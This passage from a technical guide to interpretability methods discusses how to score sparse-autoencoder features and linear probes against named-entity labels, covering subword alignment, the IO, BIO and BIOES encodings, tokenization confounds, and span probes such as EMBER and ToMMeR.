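| Average, threshold above 0.5 | 10 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 0.67 |

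The average has two rows because the feature's mean activation on *Barclays* is 0.5.

The **all pieces** rule gives long and rare names more weight, since a name with six pieces counts six times. Weighting each piece by one over the number of pieces in its word removes the imbalance between words. With these weights, F1 in the example is 0.74. If the encoding has a "begin" label for the first token of an entity and an "inside" label for the rest, copying a word's label to all its pieces would make *Barclays* look like two organisations. The code in the Hugging Face course avoids this by changing "begin" to "inside" on every piece after the first in a word.

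Hugging Face's *Token classification* manual page labels only the first piece of each word and gives the others −100. Every word then has the same weight, and the begin label stays at the start of the name. In a model that reads from left to right, however, the activation at *Bar* in *Barclays* cannot depend on *clays*, so at that point the word could still be *Barcelona*. Bondielli and colleagues chose the first piece because a word's identity first becomes available there, but only part of a split word's identity is available at its first piece.

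Labeling only the last piece of each word also weights words equally, and the model has processed the whole word by that point. *From Tokens to Words* (2024) reports that the activation at the last piece of a split word can usually be decoded as the full word after three to five layers, but this never works for 23% of split words. If *Barclays* is split into *Bar* and *clays*, its begin label goes on *clays*, so a feature that marks the beginnings of names is not counted as correct for being active on *Bar*.

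**Averaging** the vectors of a word's pieces gives each word one vector, so every word counts once and has at most one begin label. *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT* (Dalvi, Khan and colleagues, 2022) averages the pieces before clustering words. The drawback is that averaging dilutes features that are active on only some of the pieces. If an SAE feature is active on one of a word's four pieces, averaging cuts its value to a quarter. *Impact of Subword Pooling Strategy on Cross-lingual Event Detection* (2023) also criticises averaging for treating all pieces as equally important, and proposes learning a weight for each one.

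Ács, Kádár and Kornai (2021) give the best comparison of these rules in *Subword Pooling Makes a Difference*. They trained small classifiers on the frozen activations of two multilingual models. For English NER with multilingual BERT, the scores were 91.0 with the first piece, 90.7 with the last and 91.2 with the average. For Korean, where the tokenizer splits 76% of words, compared with 14% in English, they were 92.8, 92.1 and 93.3. The choice mattered far more for grammar. Accuracy on Finnish noun case, which depends on word endings, was 33.0% with the first piece and 90.7% with the last.

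These small differences for NER may not carry over to current language models. BERT attends in both directions, so the activation at a word's first piece can include information about the later ones. In five left-to-right models, Sakata and colleagues found nearly the same trends with the last token of a name as with the average over its tokens. The main exception was the input layer of Llama-2 7B, where averaging did better at grouping different names for the same entity, probably because it retains more of the spelling. But they included each sentence twice in the input and took the activations from the second copy, so every piece could draw on the complete name in the first. The rules might differ more if each sentence appeared only once.

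Differences between alignment methods can also grow when text is split into many tokens. *FiNER* (2022) trained taggers to label numbers in financial reports, which tokenizers tend to break into many pieces. Using only the first piece raised the F1 averaged over entity types from 72.6 to 77.1. Replacing each number with a special token that the tokenizer keeps whole raised it to 78.9.

If a feature is hypothesized to be active throughout a name, labelling all pieces tests this most directly, because the hypothesis applies to every token. A score on first pieces alone should also be reported. A feature that does well on all pieces but poorly on first pieces may be responding to how the tokenizer splits words.

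### When a continuation piece passes for an entity

Tokenizers usually encode common strings as single tokens and split rare ones into several. *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?* (2023) sampled tokenizations of Twitter text for GPT-2. Frequent strings were a single token in 83% of the samples and three or more tokens in 3%. Rare strings were a single token in 31% and three or more tokens in 40%.

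Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?*, looked up 497,583 first names from Florida voter records in twelve tokenizers. Only 23,095 were a single token in at least one tokenizer, and 4,052 in all twelve. In a subset of relatively common names, 50% of those associated with men were a single token in at least one tokenizer, compared with 26% of those associated with women. Names associated with men were still more likely to be single tokens after adjusting for frequency and length.

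Continuation pieces (all pieces of a word after the first) are likely to be more common inside names than outside them. Suppose a text has 1,000 words, 100 of them in names. Each name word has two pieces, so the names contain 100 continuation pieces, while the other 900 words contain 90 in total.

| | In a name | Not in a name |
|---|---|---|
| First pieces | 100 | 900 |
| Continuation pieces | 100 | 90 |

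A feature that is active on every continuation piece has a precision of 100/190 and a recall of 100/200 against the entity signal. A researcher could easily mistake it for a weak entity feature, because its F1 is 0.51 (compared with 0.16 for a feature active on 190 random tokens), its φ is 0.42 and its AUROC is 0.70.

Models process the later pieces of split words differently from single-token words. *From Tokens to Words* found that in the first two layers, the last piece of a split word attends more to the tokens just before it than a single-token word does. Feucht and colleagues trained linear probes on Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b to identify a token and its neighbours from the activation at that token. At the last token of names like *Star Wars*, the probes' accuracy dropped sharply in the early layers, as if the model had overwritten the separate tokens with a representation of the whole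 name. This drop isn't specific to named entities, since it also occurred at the last token of ordinary words that the tokenizer had split.

A researcher can check for this confound by treating the `continues` list as a feature and scoring it against the entity signal. Any proposed entity feature should clearly beat this baseline score, which is φ = 0.42 in the example. Beating it is not enough to show that the feature tracks entities, because the feature could combine continuation status with something else, such as capital letters.

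The next step is to calculate AUROC separately for first pieces and continuation pieces. A pure continuation feature scores 0.5 in both groups, since it is never active on first pieces and always active on continuation pieces. A feature that tracks names should score well above 0.5 in both. A feature that does so only among continuation pieces may still track names, but only after the model has processed more than the first piece. F1 is a poor choice for comparing the groups, because 53% of the continuation pieces are in names and only 10% of the first pieces are.

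Scoring only first pieces does not entirely remove the confound, because a feature may respond to the difference between a fragment like *Bar* and a whole-word token. A stricter test compares names with surrounding ordinary words that have the same number of pieces. Nayeem and Rafiei paired 200 single-token names with names of two or three tokens, matching them on frequency, length and demographic associations. A feature for person names should respond to both names in a pair, though perhaps not equally strongly. The researchers found systematic differences in the models' internal associations with the two groups, but they could not match the names on how often they appeared in each model's training data.

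The size of the confound also depends on the tokenizer. An and Rudinger (2023), in *Nichelle and Nancy*, note that *Nancy* is one token for BERT but two for GPT-2. In Nayeem and Rafiei's comparison, DeepSeek's vocabulary had 4,998 single-token first names and Aya's had 20,020. If one model seems to represent entities better than another, researchers have to calculate the continuation baseline for each before they can attribute the difference to the models' activations.

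## Choosing an encoding: IO, BIO or BIOES

Alignment maps each name to a run of model tokens, and an encoding turns those runs into one label per token. The common encodings were first used to find noun phrases, and NER systems adopted them later. Both tasks require rebuilding whole phrases or names from predicted labels, but a probing study often doesn't. Labeling each token 1 or 0 is enough to test whether a feature is active inside names. The encoding matters more when the hypothesis is about where names begin or end.

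### The encodings

*Text Chunking using Transformation-Based Learning* (Ramshaw and Marcus, 1995) describes a program for finding simple noun phrases like *the third quarter*. Brackets around phrases have to come in matching pairs, which is awkward for a program that makes one local decision at a time, so the paper labels each word instead. B marks the first word of a phrase that directly follows another phrase, I marks every other word in a phrase, and O marks words outside any phrase.

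In *Representing Text Chunks*, Tjong Kim Sang and Veenstra (1999) named this encoding IOB1. They compared it with IOB2, which they credit to Ratnaparkhi (1998). In IOB2, which most people now call BIO, every phrase starts with B. The simpler IO encoding has no B. BIOES adds two labels to BIO: E for the last token of a name and S for a single-token name. BILOU is the same encoding with L (last) and U (unit) in place of E and S.

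| | Yesterday | the | Bank | of | England | sold | Barclays | Lloyds | shares | . |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IO | O | O | I | I | I | O | I | I | O | O |
| IOB1 | O | O | I | I | I | O | I | B | O | O |
| IOB2 (BIO) | O | O | B | I | I | O | B | B | O | O |
| BIOES | O | O | B | I | E | O | S | S | O | O |
| BILOU | O | O | B | I | L | O | U | U | O | O |

Every label except O usually includes the entity type, as in B-ORG. With T entity types, IO therefore has T + 1 labels, IOB1 and IOB2 have 2T + 1, and BIOES has 4T + 1. That gives 5, 9 and 17 labels for the four CoNLL-2003 types, and 19, 37 and 73 for spaCy's eighteen types.

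The same letter can mean different things in different files. Lignos and Kamyab (2020) warn in *If You Build Your Own NER Scorer, Non-replicable Results Will Come* that the acronym in a paper doesn't reliably identify the encoding, because early work confused IOB1 with IOB2. The original CoNLL-2003 files use IOB1, as Tjong Kim Sang and De Meulder explain, so a B appears there only when a name immediately follows another of the same type. A researcher who used those B labels to mark where names begin would get a signal of almost all zeros.

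IOB1 is a poor choice for probing. When *Lloyds* directly follows *Barclays*, it gives *Barclays* an I and *Lloyds* a B, although both are one-word company names. IOB2 gives a name the same labels regardless of the words next to it.

### Which conversions lose information

If names don't overlap, a program can convert between IOB1, IOB2 and BIOES without losing information, and can recover the exact spans from any of them. (Nested names need several layers of labels.) Converting to IO discards the boundary between adjacent company names such as *Barclays* and *Lloyds*. Converting back to BIO will then normally label the two words B I, as a single company named *Barclays Lloyds*.

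Removing the entity types can discard further boundaries. Tjong Kim Sang and Veenstra's example sentence contains the words *Hong Kong Monday*. Under spaCy's types, *Hong Kong* is a place and *Monday* is a date, so typed IO labels keep them apart. An "any entity" signal merges them into a single three-token run.

The safest approach is to save the entity spans and generate labels from them after tokenization. If the tokenizer splits *Barclays* into *Bar* and *clays*, for example, a single S label has to become B on *Bar* and E on *clays*.

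Tjong Kim Sang and Veenstra describe IO as a partial representation and complete it with a second list that marks only the first word of each phrase. This works well for probing because both lists are already binary signals:

- whole span: 0 0 1 1 1 0 1 1 0 0
- begin: 0 0 1 0 0 0 1 1 0 0

Together they determine all three spans.

### How much IO costs

Perfect IO labels have a token-level F1 of 1 on the example, but they merge *Barclays* and *Lloyds*. As the first section calculated, span-level F1 is then only 0.40. The general formula shows how unusual that sentence is. Suppose a text has N names, and in k places two names of the same type touch (never three in a row). Merging each pair leaves N − k predicted names, of which N − 2k are correct, so

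F1 = 2(N − 2k) / (2N − k)

With N = 3 and k = 1, this gives 2/5.

Adjacent noun phrases are fairly common. In Tjong Kim Sang and Veenstra's example sentence, two of the six noun phrases directly follow another, which explains why Ramshaw and Marcus needed a B label. Adjacent names are much less common. *SpeedRead* (Al-Rfou and Skiena, 2013) reports that B labels make up less than 0.2% of the entity labels in CoNLL-2003. If names average 1.5 words, about 0.3% of them directly follow another of the same type, and perfect IO labels still reach a span-level F1 of about 0.995. *SpeedRead* also reports that a later version of Stanford's tagger dropped the B label and used IO.

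IO loses more on lists, tables and sports results, which put names side by side more often than ordinary prose does. *A Comparison of Tagging Strategies for Statistical Information Extraction* (Siefkes, 2006) gives the example of a seminar announcement in which only a line break separates two speakers. The language also matters. *Effects of Multiple Annotation Schemes on Arabic Named Entity Recognition* (Belhajem, 2024) cites a study in which BIO beat IO on Russian, where names often stand next to each other. Counting the touching pairs in a corpus takes a few lines of code, and the formula then gives the exact ceiling.

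### What experiments with taggers found

Researchers have compared encodings since the 1990s, first on noun phrases and later on names, with conflicting results. Tjong Kim Sang and Veenstra tested seven representations on noun phrases and judged that the choice made no significant difference. F1 ranged from 91.8 for IOB2 to 92.4 for IOB1.

Siefkes compared encodings on thirteen kinds of detail, such as the speaker of a seminar or the buyer of a company. No encoding significantly beat IOB2 on any of them. IO was significantly worse than IOB2 on only one or two. BIOES did worst overall and was significantly worse than IOB2 in about half of the comparisons.

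Ratinov and Roth (2009), in *Design Challenges and Misconceptions in Named Entity Recognition*, reached the opposite conclusion, that BIOES, which they call BILOU, significantly outperforms BIO. Many later taggers adopted it. On the CoNLL-2003 test set, Ratinov and Roth's system scored 90.57 with BILOU and 89.15 with BIO, but on the development set BIO led by 93.61 to 93.28. The development set comes from the same month as the training data, while the test set comes from four months later and mentions quite different names. BILOU also led on both parts of MUC7, a news corpus the system had not been trained on. These results are consistent with BILOU helping on unfamiliar names, but four comparisons from one system are too few to establish this.

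With neural taggers, the gap between BIO and BIOES is small. *Capturing Long-range Contextual Dependencies with Memory-enhanced Conditional Random Fields* (2017) used BIO partly because Lample and colleagues had seen little improvement from BIOES. In Lignos and Kamyab's experiments on CoNLL-2003, BIOES scored 0.1 to 0.3 points higher, depending on how the tagger represented spelling. *Extrinsic Factors Affecting the Accuracy of Biomedical NER* (2023) found a somewhat larger gap on medical text, 74.47 against 73.74.

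IO performed best in two recent comparisons on Arabic text. Belhajem trained three kinds of classifier on newspaper text, and each did best with IO and worst with BIOES. Ait Talghalit, Alami and Ouatik El Alaoui fine-tuned AraBERT, an Arabic version of BERT, to find disease names, and also got the best results with IO (*Exploring Different Annotation Schemes for Single and Consecutive Named Entity Recognition*, 2025).

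| Experiment | IO | BIO | BIOES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siefkes, speakers in seminar announcements | 82.0 | 85.4 | 84.2 |
| Ratinov and Roth, CoNLL-2003 test set | – | 89.15 | 90.57 |
| Ratinov and Roth, CoNLL-2003 development set | – | 93.61 | 93.28 |
| Lignos and Kamyab, CoNLL-2003 test set, one of three taggers | – | 89.93 | 90.20 |
| Belhajem, Arabic news, best-known tagging method (CRF) | 72.18 | 70.62 | 66.33 |
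| Ait Talghalit and colleagues, Arabic disease names | 99.84 | 99.55 | 97.41 |

The scoring may explain part of the Arabic results. Belhajem left the O label out of the calculation, which suggests the scores count labels, not whole names. Suppose a tagger finds all five organisation tokens in the example but treats *Barclays Lloyds* as one company. Counting labels other than O, its F1 is 1.00 under IO, 0.80 under BIO (one label wrong) and 0.60 under BIOES (two wrong). The same mistake lowers the score more when the encoding has more labels. *Comparative Analysis of Extrinsic Factors for NER in French* (2024) avoided this problem by converting every tagger's output to IO before scoring, and BIOES came first.

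Ait Talghalit and colleagues also report that BIOES did better than BIO on "consecutive" entities, by which they mean names of several words, such as *primary brain cancer*. The result therefore doesn't apply to separate names that appear side by side.

The thesis *DeformAr* (2025) points out that most comparisons of these encodings report F1 and rarely investigate why one scores higher. The best encoding seems to vary with the learning algorithm, the language and the scoring, and the differences between modern taggers are mostly small.

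### Invalid label sequences

Some label sequences break the rules of their encoding. In BIO, an I can't follow an O, because every name has to start with B. Lignos and Kamyab give the example of a tagger whose training data often had *Jones* as the second word of a name but never had *Charity* as the first. It might label *Charity Jones* O I. A lenient scorer treats the stray I as the start of a name, so it counts both a wrong prediction, *Jones*, and a missed name, *Charity Jones*, while a strict scorer ignores the stray I and counts only the missed name.

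Lignos and Kamyab discovered the problem when they could not reproduce the scores of a popular NER toolkit. They scored the same predictions both ways. For taggers that choose each token's label independently, the toolkit's stricter scoring raised test F1 by an average of 0.52 points with BIO and 0.58 with BIOES. These increases are about twice the largest difference they found between the two encodings. Early in training, when taggers produce more invalid sequences, the two scoring methods could differ by several points.

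The gap almost vanished for taggers with a conditional random field (CRF), a final layer that scores the whole sequence of labels and can learn that I doesn't follow O. A linear probe labels each token from that token's activations alone, so it can predict an I right after an O, and its span-level score depends on the researcher's rule for handling such stray labels. The write-up should include that rule and the score under at least one alternative. With only one entity type, IO avoids the issue because every sequence of I and O is valid.

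### Why taggers don't settle the choice for probing

A tagger's encoding is a means of extracting names from text, so extra labels are worth having if they help the tagger learn, even if the labels themselves are of no interest. But in a probing study, each label is a claim about what the activations contain, so a better tagger score is not a reason to prefer one encoding over another.

The encodings also differ in how many examples they provide for each label. A fine-tuned tagger can adapt all its weights and share what it learns across labels, while a linear probe has to learn a separate set of weights for each label. Suppose a text of 1,000 tokens has 100 tokens in names, divided equally among four types, with B, I, E and S in the same proportions as in the example sentence. IO provides 25 examples of each entity label. For each type, BIOES provides 5 examples each of B, I and E, and 10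 of S. If a probe does badly on E-LOC, the activations may lack the information, or the probe may have been trained on too few endings of place names.

The tagger experiment closest to probing is by Ait Talghalit and colleagues, who trained a linear classifier on AraBERT's activations. Its F1 was 97.2 with IO, 96.8 with BIO and 95.4 with BIOES. A boosted ensemble of simple classifiers trained on the same activations scored 94.7 with IO but 9.3 with BIOES, so some classifiers are far more sensitive to the number of labels than others.

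Tokenization also changes what the labels mean. The S label marks one-word names in a word-based corpus, but single-token names in a language model's input. With Pythia's tokenizer, only 13% of the names in the CoNLL-2003 test set are single tokens, and these are likely to be the common ones. A feature that matches the S signal might therefore respond to common names. In BIOES, whether a name's first token is labeled S or B also depends on whether the name continues, and a left-to-right model hasn't processed the next token at that point.

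The "inside" signal, which marks every token of a name after the first, has a different problem: those tokens are often continuation pieces. In the previous section's example, 100 name words had two pieces each, and ordinary words contributed another 90 continuation pieces. If each of those name words is a complete name, the inside signal consists of the 100 second pieces. A feature that is active on every continuation piece then has an F1 of 0.69 against the inside signal, compared with 0.51 against the whole-span signal, and its φ rises from 0.42 to 0.69. A researcher therefore needs the continuation baseline even more when testing the inside signal than when testing whole spans.

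### The penalty for a mismatched signal

Researchers score individual features against one binary signal at a time, so they have to decide which BIO labels count as 1. If that choice doesn't match what the feature detects, even a perfect feature scores badly.

Suppose a feature is active on all five organisation tokens and nowhere else, and a researcher scores it against the begin signal. It has three true positives (*Bank*, *Barclays*, *Lloyds*), two false positives (*of*, *England*), no false negatives and five true negatives. Precision is 3/5 and recall is 1, so F1 is 0.75, and

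φ = (3 × 5 − 2 × 0) / √(5 × 5 × 3 × 7) = 15/22.9 = 0.655

The next table gives F1 and φ for every pairing of four signals. "Begin" combines the B and S labels of BIOES, and "end" combines E and S. F1 and φ are the same whichever member of a pair is treated as the feature.

| | Whole span | Begin | Inside | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole span | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.75 / 0.65 | 0.57 / 0.50 | 0.75 / 0.65 |
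| Begin | 0.75 / 0.65 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.00 / −0.33 | 0.67 / 0.52 |
| Inside | 0.57 / 0.50 | 0.00 / −0.33 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.40 / 0.22 |
| End | 0.75 / 0.65 | 0.67 / 0.52 | 0.40 / 0.22 | 1.00 / 1.00 |

Against the begin signal, the capital-letter feature from the first section gets the same scores as the perfect entity detector, 0.75 and 0.655. Unlike the entity detector, it is active on *Yesterday* and not on *of*, but both features cover all three beginnings and have the same number of false positives, so the two can't be distinguished by these scores. Against the whole-span signal, the entity detector scores 1.00 and the capital-letter feature scores 0.80.

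The penalty grows with name length. If the average name has L tokens, a perfect whole-span feature has a precision of 1/L against the begin signal and an F1 of 2/(L + 1), which is 0.50 for three tokens. Against the inside signal, its F1 is 2(L − 1)/(2L − 1), which is 0.80 for three tokens. A researcher who tried only the begin and inside signals might therefore report an "inside" feature when the feature covers the whole name.

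Using the raw B label of BIOES is worse, because it excludes one-token names. In the example it marks only *Bank*, so a feature that is active on the first token of every name and nowhere else has an F1 of 0.50 against it.

A feature can also score low against the whole-span signal because it covers only part of each name and another feature covers the rest. If one SAE feature is active at the beginnings of names and another on the remaining tokens, they score 0.75 and 0.57 separately, but a list that is 1 wherever either feature is active scores 1.00. Such combinations are worth checking when the best features for begin and inside differ.

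### Boundary labels as a probe's target

Boundary labels can be useful targets when the question is about boundaries. *FBS* (Wang, 2026) introduces a modified transformer that groups tokens into chunks and skips some of its layers to save computation. To compare how well different versions represented the chunks, Wang trained a linear probe on each model's frozen activations at one fixed layer. The probe labeled each token B, I, O, or S (for a one-token chunk). The silver labels came from a Chinese word-segmentation program and a list of idioms, so the chunks were words and idioms, not names.

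Wang recommends weighting each label by the inverse of its frequency during training, for the same reason that Obeso and colleagues gave entity tokens extra weight. In the 1,000-token text above, with 900 O tokens and 20 B tokens, an error on a B token would count 45 times as much as one on an O token. But weighting also makes the probe predict rare labels more readily, which raises recall and usually lowers precision, and its probabilities no longer reflect how common the labels are. Any threshold should therefore come from separate, unweighted data.

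The score was macro-F1, the unweighted average of the F1 scores for the four labels. A probe that always predicts O on the 1,000-token text has a macro-F1 of 0.24, because the other three labels score zero. Wang's probe reached 0.80 on the ordinary model (Qwen3-4B with the same additional training text) and 0.88 on the full modified version.

That improvement is unsurprising because Wang trained the modified model to predict the same kind of labels. Without this part of the training, the score was 0.79. The ordinary model's score of 0.80 is more interesting for probing because that model never saw the labels. It suggests that much of the boundary information is available to a linear probe without training the model on the labels, although finding out how much of it the probe memorised word by word would require a control task.

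Wang also decided in advance how to handle invalid sequences, treating a stray I as O. Ramshaw and Marcus had to make a similar choice for IOB1, and read a B after an O as an I. These repairs affect any score for complete chunks, but not a macro-F1 over token labels.

### Testing several signals

For a single feature or a binary probe, it is most informative to test the whole-span, begin, inside and end signals separately and report all four scores. These can then be compared with the table of pairings. If a feature has a whole-span score of 1.00, a begin score of 0.75 is not evidence that it responds specially to beginnings, because overlap alone between the two signals produces that score.

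To separate the two questions more cleanly, a researcher can divide the comparison into two parts:

1. Compare the first tokens of names with tokens outside names, ignoring the other tokens in names.
2. Compare the first tokens of names with the later tokens of names, ignoring everything outside.

A perfect whole-span feature has an AUROC of 1 in the first comparison and 0.5 in the second. A perfect begin feature has an AUROC of 1 in both. The second comparison works best on names whose later tokens start new words, like *of* and *England*, because otherwise a feature for word beginnings would be mistaken for a feature for name beginnings.

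BIO is a sensible default for a probe that has to recover complete names, because it marks every boundary with about half as many labels as BIOES. BIOES is worth using when the hypothesis concerns the ends of names or one-token names and the text contains enough examples of each. IO is enough to test whether the activations distinguish names from other text.

Trying several signals also makes it more likely that some feature will score well by chance. Testing four signals on the largest SAE dictionary that Bricken and colleagues trained, with 131,072 features, means 524,288 comparisons. At the usual 5% significance level, about 26,000 would be significant even if no feature were related to names. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of comparisons, which here gives about one in ten million.

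Such a correction is necessary but helps little on its own, because neighbouring tokens are not independent and, with millions of tokens, even a trivial correlation can pass a very strict test. It is more useful to choose the feature, signal and activation threshold on one set of documents and report F1 and φ on another. The second set played no part in the selection, so it gives a fair estimate of how well the feature matches the signal.

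If there is too little text to divide, a researcher can shift each document's signals by a random number of tokens, wrapping around at the end. This keeps the number and length of the names but breaks their connection to the activations. The researcher then records the best score across all features and all four signals, and repeats this with perhaps 1,000 different shifts. A real match should exceed at least 95% of those best scores. Because each repetition includes the whole search, the test accounts for the overlap between the signals. It rules out only chance, so a feature for capital letters would still pass easily.

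## Choosing which tokens of a span to score

When a name has several tokens, a researcher can look for an entity feature at any of them, and the choice can change the result. Most current language models process text from left to right, so the activations at a token depend only on that token and the ones before it. In the Bank of England sentence, the activations at *Barclays* don't depend on *Lloyds*, which comes later. If the next word were *Bank*, *Barclays* would be the start of a longer name, but its activations would be the same.

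### What the activations cannot contain

This limit matters most for the end label, which marks the last token of a name, and the single label, which marks a one-token name. Suppose 100 sentences are identical up to and including *New York*. In 70 of them the name stops there, and in 30 it continues, as in *New York Film Festival*. The activations at *York* are the same in all 100, so any probe gives them the same score, and its AUROC for "this token ends a name" is 0.5. A probe that labels every *York* as the end of a name still has an F1 of 0.82 (precision 0.70, recall 1), which is easy to mistake for success.

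In real text, the words before a name also vary, and they give clues about how it will continue. Language models learn to predict the next token, so the activations at *York* partly reflect how likely *Film* is to follow. A probe can therefore beat chance on end labels, but it may be detecting the model's prediction of the next token. If the probe scores badly, the model may still represent the ends of names, but only after processing the next token.

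Whole-span labels are affected less, because *York* is part of a name whether or not *Film* follows, but entity types can still be affected. In *Embedded Named Entity Recognition using Probing Classifiers*, Popovič and Färber (2024) discuss a text that begins *Harry Potter is a book title*. At *Potter*, their probe on GPT-2 XL predicted a person. When the next sentence mentioned the book again, the probe correctly predicted a work of art, because the word *book* now came before the name.

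Their system, EMBER, adds two small classifiers to a frozen model. One predicts an entity type from the activations at each token. The other predicts whether two tokens are the first and last of a name. It uses attention weights, which determine how much each earlier token contributes to the computation at the current one. Popovič and Färber trained two versions of this second classifier, one using the attention from the name's last token to its first, and one using the attention from the token after the name to the name's first token. For GPT-2 XL, using the token after the name raised F1 from 91.1 to 94.2 on CoNLL-2003 and from 81.5 to 83.9 on OntoNotes. It raised F1 for all seven models they tested, on both corpora, by 1.4 to 4.2 points. These gains are fairly small, so attention at the last token already allows a good guess about whether the name is complete.

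The next table shows how well different combinations of the two classifiers found and typed whole names. The scores are F1 on the development sets, in percent.

| Method, with GPT-2 XL | CoNLL-2003 | OntoNotes |
|---|---|---|
| Type each token separately | 71.1 | 64.4 |
| Link neighbouring tokens and copy the last token's type back | 87.3 | 72.0 |
| Find the span and use its last token's type | 90.5 | 76.5 |
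| The same, but only if the last token looks like an entity | 90.5 | 79.4 |

Classifying each token separately works poorly, partly because the early tokens of a name can look like a shorter name of another type. In *New York Film Festival*, the best guess at *York* is a place, but the full name is an event. When Popovič and Färber supplied the correct spans, the last token alone was enough to identify the type of 95.5% of names in CoNLL-2003 and 92.7% in OntoNotes. Cases like *Harry Potter*, where the decisive words come after the name, therefore make up at most about 5% and 7% of names in the two datasets. The share may be larger in languages where the relevant context more often follows the name.

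### Two ways to supply the missing context

The simplest remedy is to use the activations at the following token. At *sold*, the model has processed enough text to establish that *Bank of England* is complete. The researcher shifts the end signal one place to the right, so 0 0 0 0 1 0 1 1 0 0 becomes 0 0 0 0 0 1 0 1 1 0. A name at the end of a text has no following token, so it should get IGNORE.

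Shifting the signal creates a new confound, because some words are especially common after names. A feature for the possessive *'s* or for verbs like *said* could score well against the shifted signal without responding to names. To rule this out, the researcher can compare the feature's activation on *said* after a name with its activation on *said* after a pronoun or an ordinary noun.

The other remedy, used by Sakata and colleagues, is to feed the sentence to the model twice and take the activations from the second copy. This leaves every label on its original token. However, word-for-word repetition is unusual in text, and the model can predict most of the second copy by attending to the first. A feature that marks the ends of names in the second copy shows that the model can compute them with the full context, but not that it does so when the sentence appears only once. An SAE trained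 on ordinary text may also represent these activations less accurately.

The two remedies are most useful together because they help explain why a feature scores badly. If a feature scores badly against the end signal at the last token but well at the next token and in the second copy, the likely cause is missing context. If it scores badly in all three places, it probably doesn't mark the ends of names.

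### Telling entities apart at the last token

Sakata and colleagues used the repeated input to study whether a model's activations distinguish between entities. *Georgia* can be a country or a US state, and one rugby team appears as both *Māori All Blacks* and *NZ Maori*. They tested five left-to-right models, taking the activations at the last token of each name in about 160,000 sentences that mentioned 7,877 entities.

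For their main measure, the researchers grouped each activation vector with the nearest entity average. Purity is the share of a group that belongs to its most common entity, and inverse purity is the share of an entity's mentions that end up in its own group. F1 combines the two. This measure is misleading in high dimensions, because even random vectors score 0.99 with 4,096 dimensions. They score 0.01 with 20, so the researchers reduced all activations to 20 dimensions with linear discriminant analysis, which finds the directions that best separate labelled classes.

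With 20 dimensions, Llama-2 7B still scored about 0.9. A linear probe trained to name the entity also reached an F1 of about 0.9, so the entities are close to linearly separable. Both scores peaked about a fifth of the way through the layers, or layers 6 to 8 of 32 in Llama-2 7B.

As a baseline for these figures, FastText, which gives each word one fixed vector regardless of context, scored 0.85 after the same reduction to 20 dimensions. Most names in the data refer to the same thing nearly every time, so a vector for the spelling is often enough. Ambiguous names like *Georgia* provide stronger evidence. Sakata and colleagues summarised F1 on these names across levels of ambiguity. Llama-2 7B rose from 0.38 at the input layer to 0.87 at layer 8, while FastText scored 0.35, so the difference must come from context.

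The results show that activations at the last token distinguish the country from the state. Because every vector in this experiment belongs to a name, it doesn't test whether the activations distinguish names from other words. The layer may also not suit other tasks. Popovič and Färber, who used each sentence only once, got their best entity-typing results from GPT-2 XL at layers 30 and 36 of 48.

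### Scoring pairs of tokens

ToMMeR, the probe that Morand and colleagues trained on the Pile-NER labels, scores whole spans instead of single tokens. For a candidate span from token i to token j, it first calculates how well the two tokens match:

mᵢⱼ = cos(W_Q zᵢ, W_K zⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the activation vector at token i, W_Q and W_K are learned matrices that reduce each vector to 64 numbers, and cos is the cosine similarity, which is highest when two vectors point in the same direction. A separate linear probe gives each token a single value, vᵢ. A logistic model with five weights, θ, then estimates the probability that the span is an entity:

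p = σ(θ · [mᵢⱼ, max mₖⱼ, min mₖⱼ, vⱼ, vⱼ₊₁])

The maximum and minimum are taken over tokens k from the second to the last. For *Bank of England*, the inputs are the match between *Bank* and *England*, the strongest and weakest matches of the later tokens with *England*, the value at *England*, and the value at the next token, *sold*. Because the score includes the next token's value, the score for *New York* can fall when *Film* follows it. ToMMeR scores every span of up to 25 tokens this way, so it can propose one-token names and overlapping spans.

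The main version uses layer 6 of Llama-3.2-1B and has 274,000 parameters. Without training on the test corpora, it found an average of 93% of the annotated entities across 13 benchmarks. This average weights each benchmark by its number of text samples, 70% of which come from two large Wikipedia-based datasets. With equal weights, average recall is 88%. Recall is 95% on CoNLL-2003 and 73% on OntoNotes.

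ACE 2005, which annotates entity mentions more broadly, is the outlier at 42%. Its spans include determiners, so ToMMeR tends to predict *president* where ACE has *the president*, which counts as a miss under exact matching. ACE also marks pronouns, which Pile-NER does not. Most of the shortfall seems to come from these different annotation conventions. The OntoNotes results support this explanation because ToMMeR adapted well to that corpus. After training on OntoNotes labels, and with an added type classifier, it reached an F1 of 80% on the full task of finding and typing names.

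Precision against the annotated entities is 23%, with the same weighting as the 93%. On CoNLL-2003, where precision is 34%, ToMMeR predicts about 2.8 spans for each annotated name. Some of the extra spans are nested names or entities of types that the corpus doesn't cover, and others are general terms. Allowing overlapping spans also helps recall, because ToMMeR can include several versions of the same name. When Morand and colleagues kept only the highest-scoring spans that didn't overlap, recall fell from 88% to 75% and precision rose from 30% to 41%, in equally weighted averages.

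To estimate how many proposals were real entities, Morand and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 mini whether each of a sample of spans met Wikipedia's definition of an entity. It accepted 92.6%. Five researchers then judged 1,800 of the spans without seeing the model's answers and agreed with it 87% of the time. That is only five percentage points above the 82% agreement expected from two judges who each accept 90% of spans at random. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.36, where 1 is perfect agreement. After adjusting for the model's tendency to accept too many spans, the team estimated precision at 89.5%.

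This is a reasonable estimate for a very broad notion of entity, since ToMMeR's definition of a mention includes *philosopher* and *oxidation process*, which are not names. ToMMeR is therefore good evidence that early activations contain the boundaries of phrases that refer to things, but weaker evidence that they mark names in particular. A version trained on the output of the first layer performed almost as well as the one at layer 6, so spelling and the immediately preceding words may provide much of the information.

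Morand and colleagues also compared ToMMeR probes trained on different models. For most of the left-to-right models, the predicted spans overlapped with a Dice score (the same as F1 for two sets of spans) above 75%. They take this to mean that language models converge on a common notion of entity mentions. However, all the probes learned from the same Pile-NER labels, which could account for some of the agreement.

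### How ToMMeR compares with EMBER

EMBER and ToMMeR both use the token after a name, but ToMMeR's success is better evidence of how accessible the information is in the activations. EMBER learns from each corpus's own labels, and its span classifier is a network with up to 4,096 hidden units that uses attention weights from every layer (1,200 per pair of tokens in GPT-2 XL). ToMMeR uses a single early layer and much simpler calculations.

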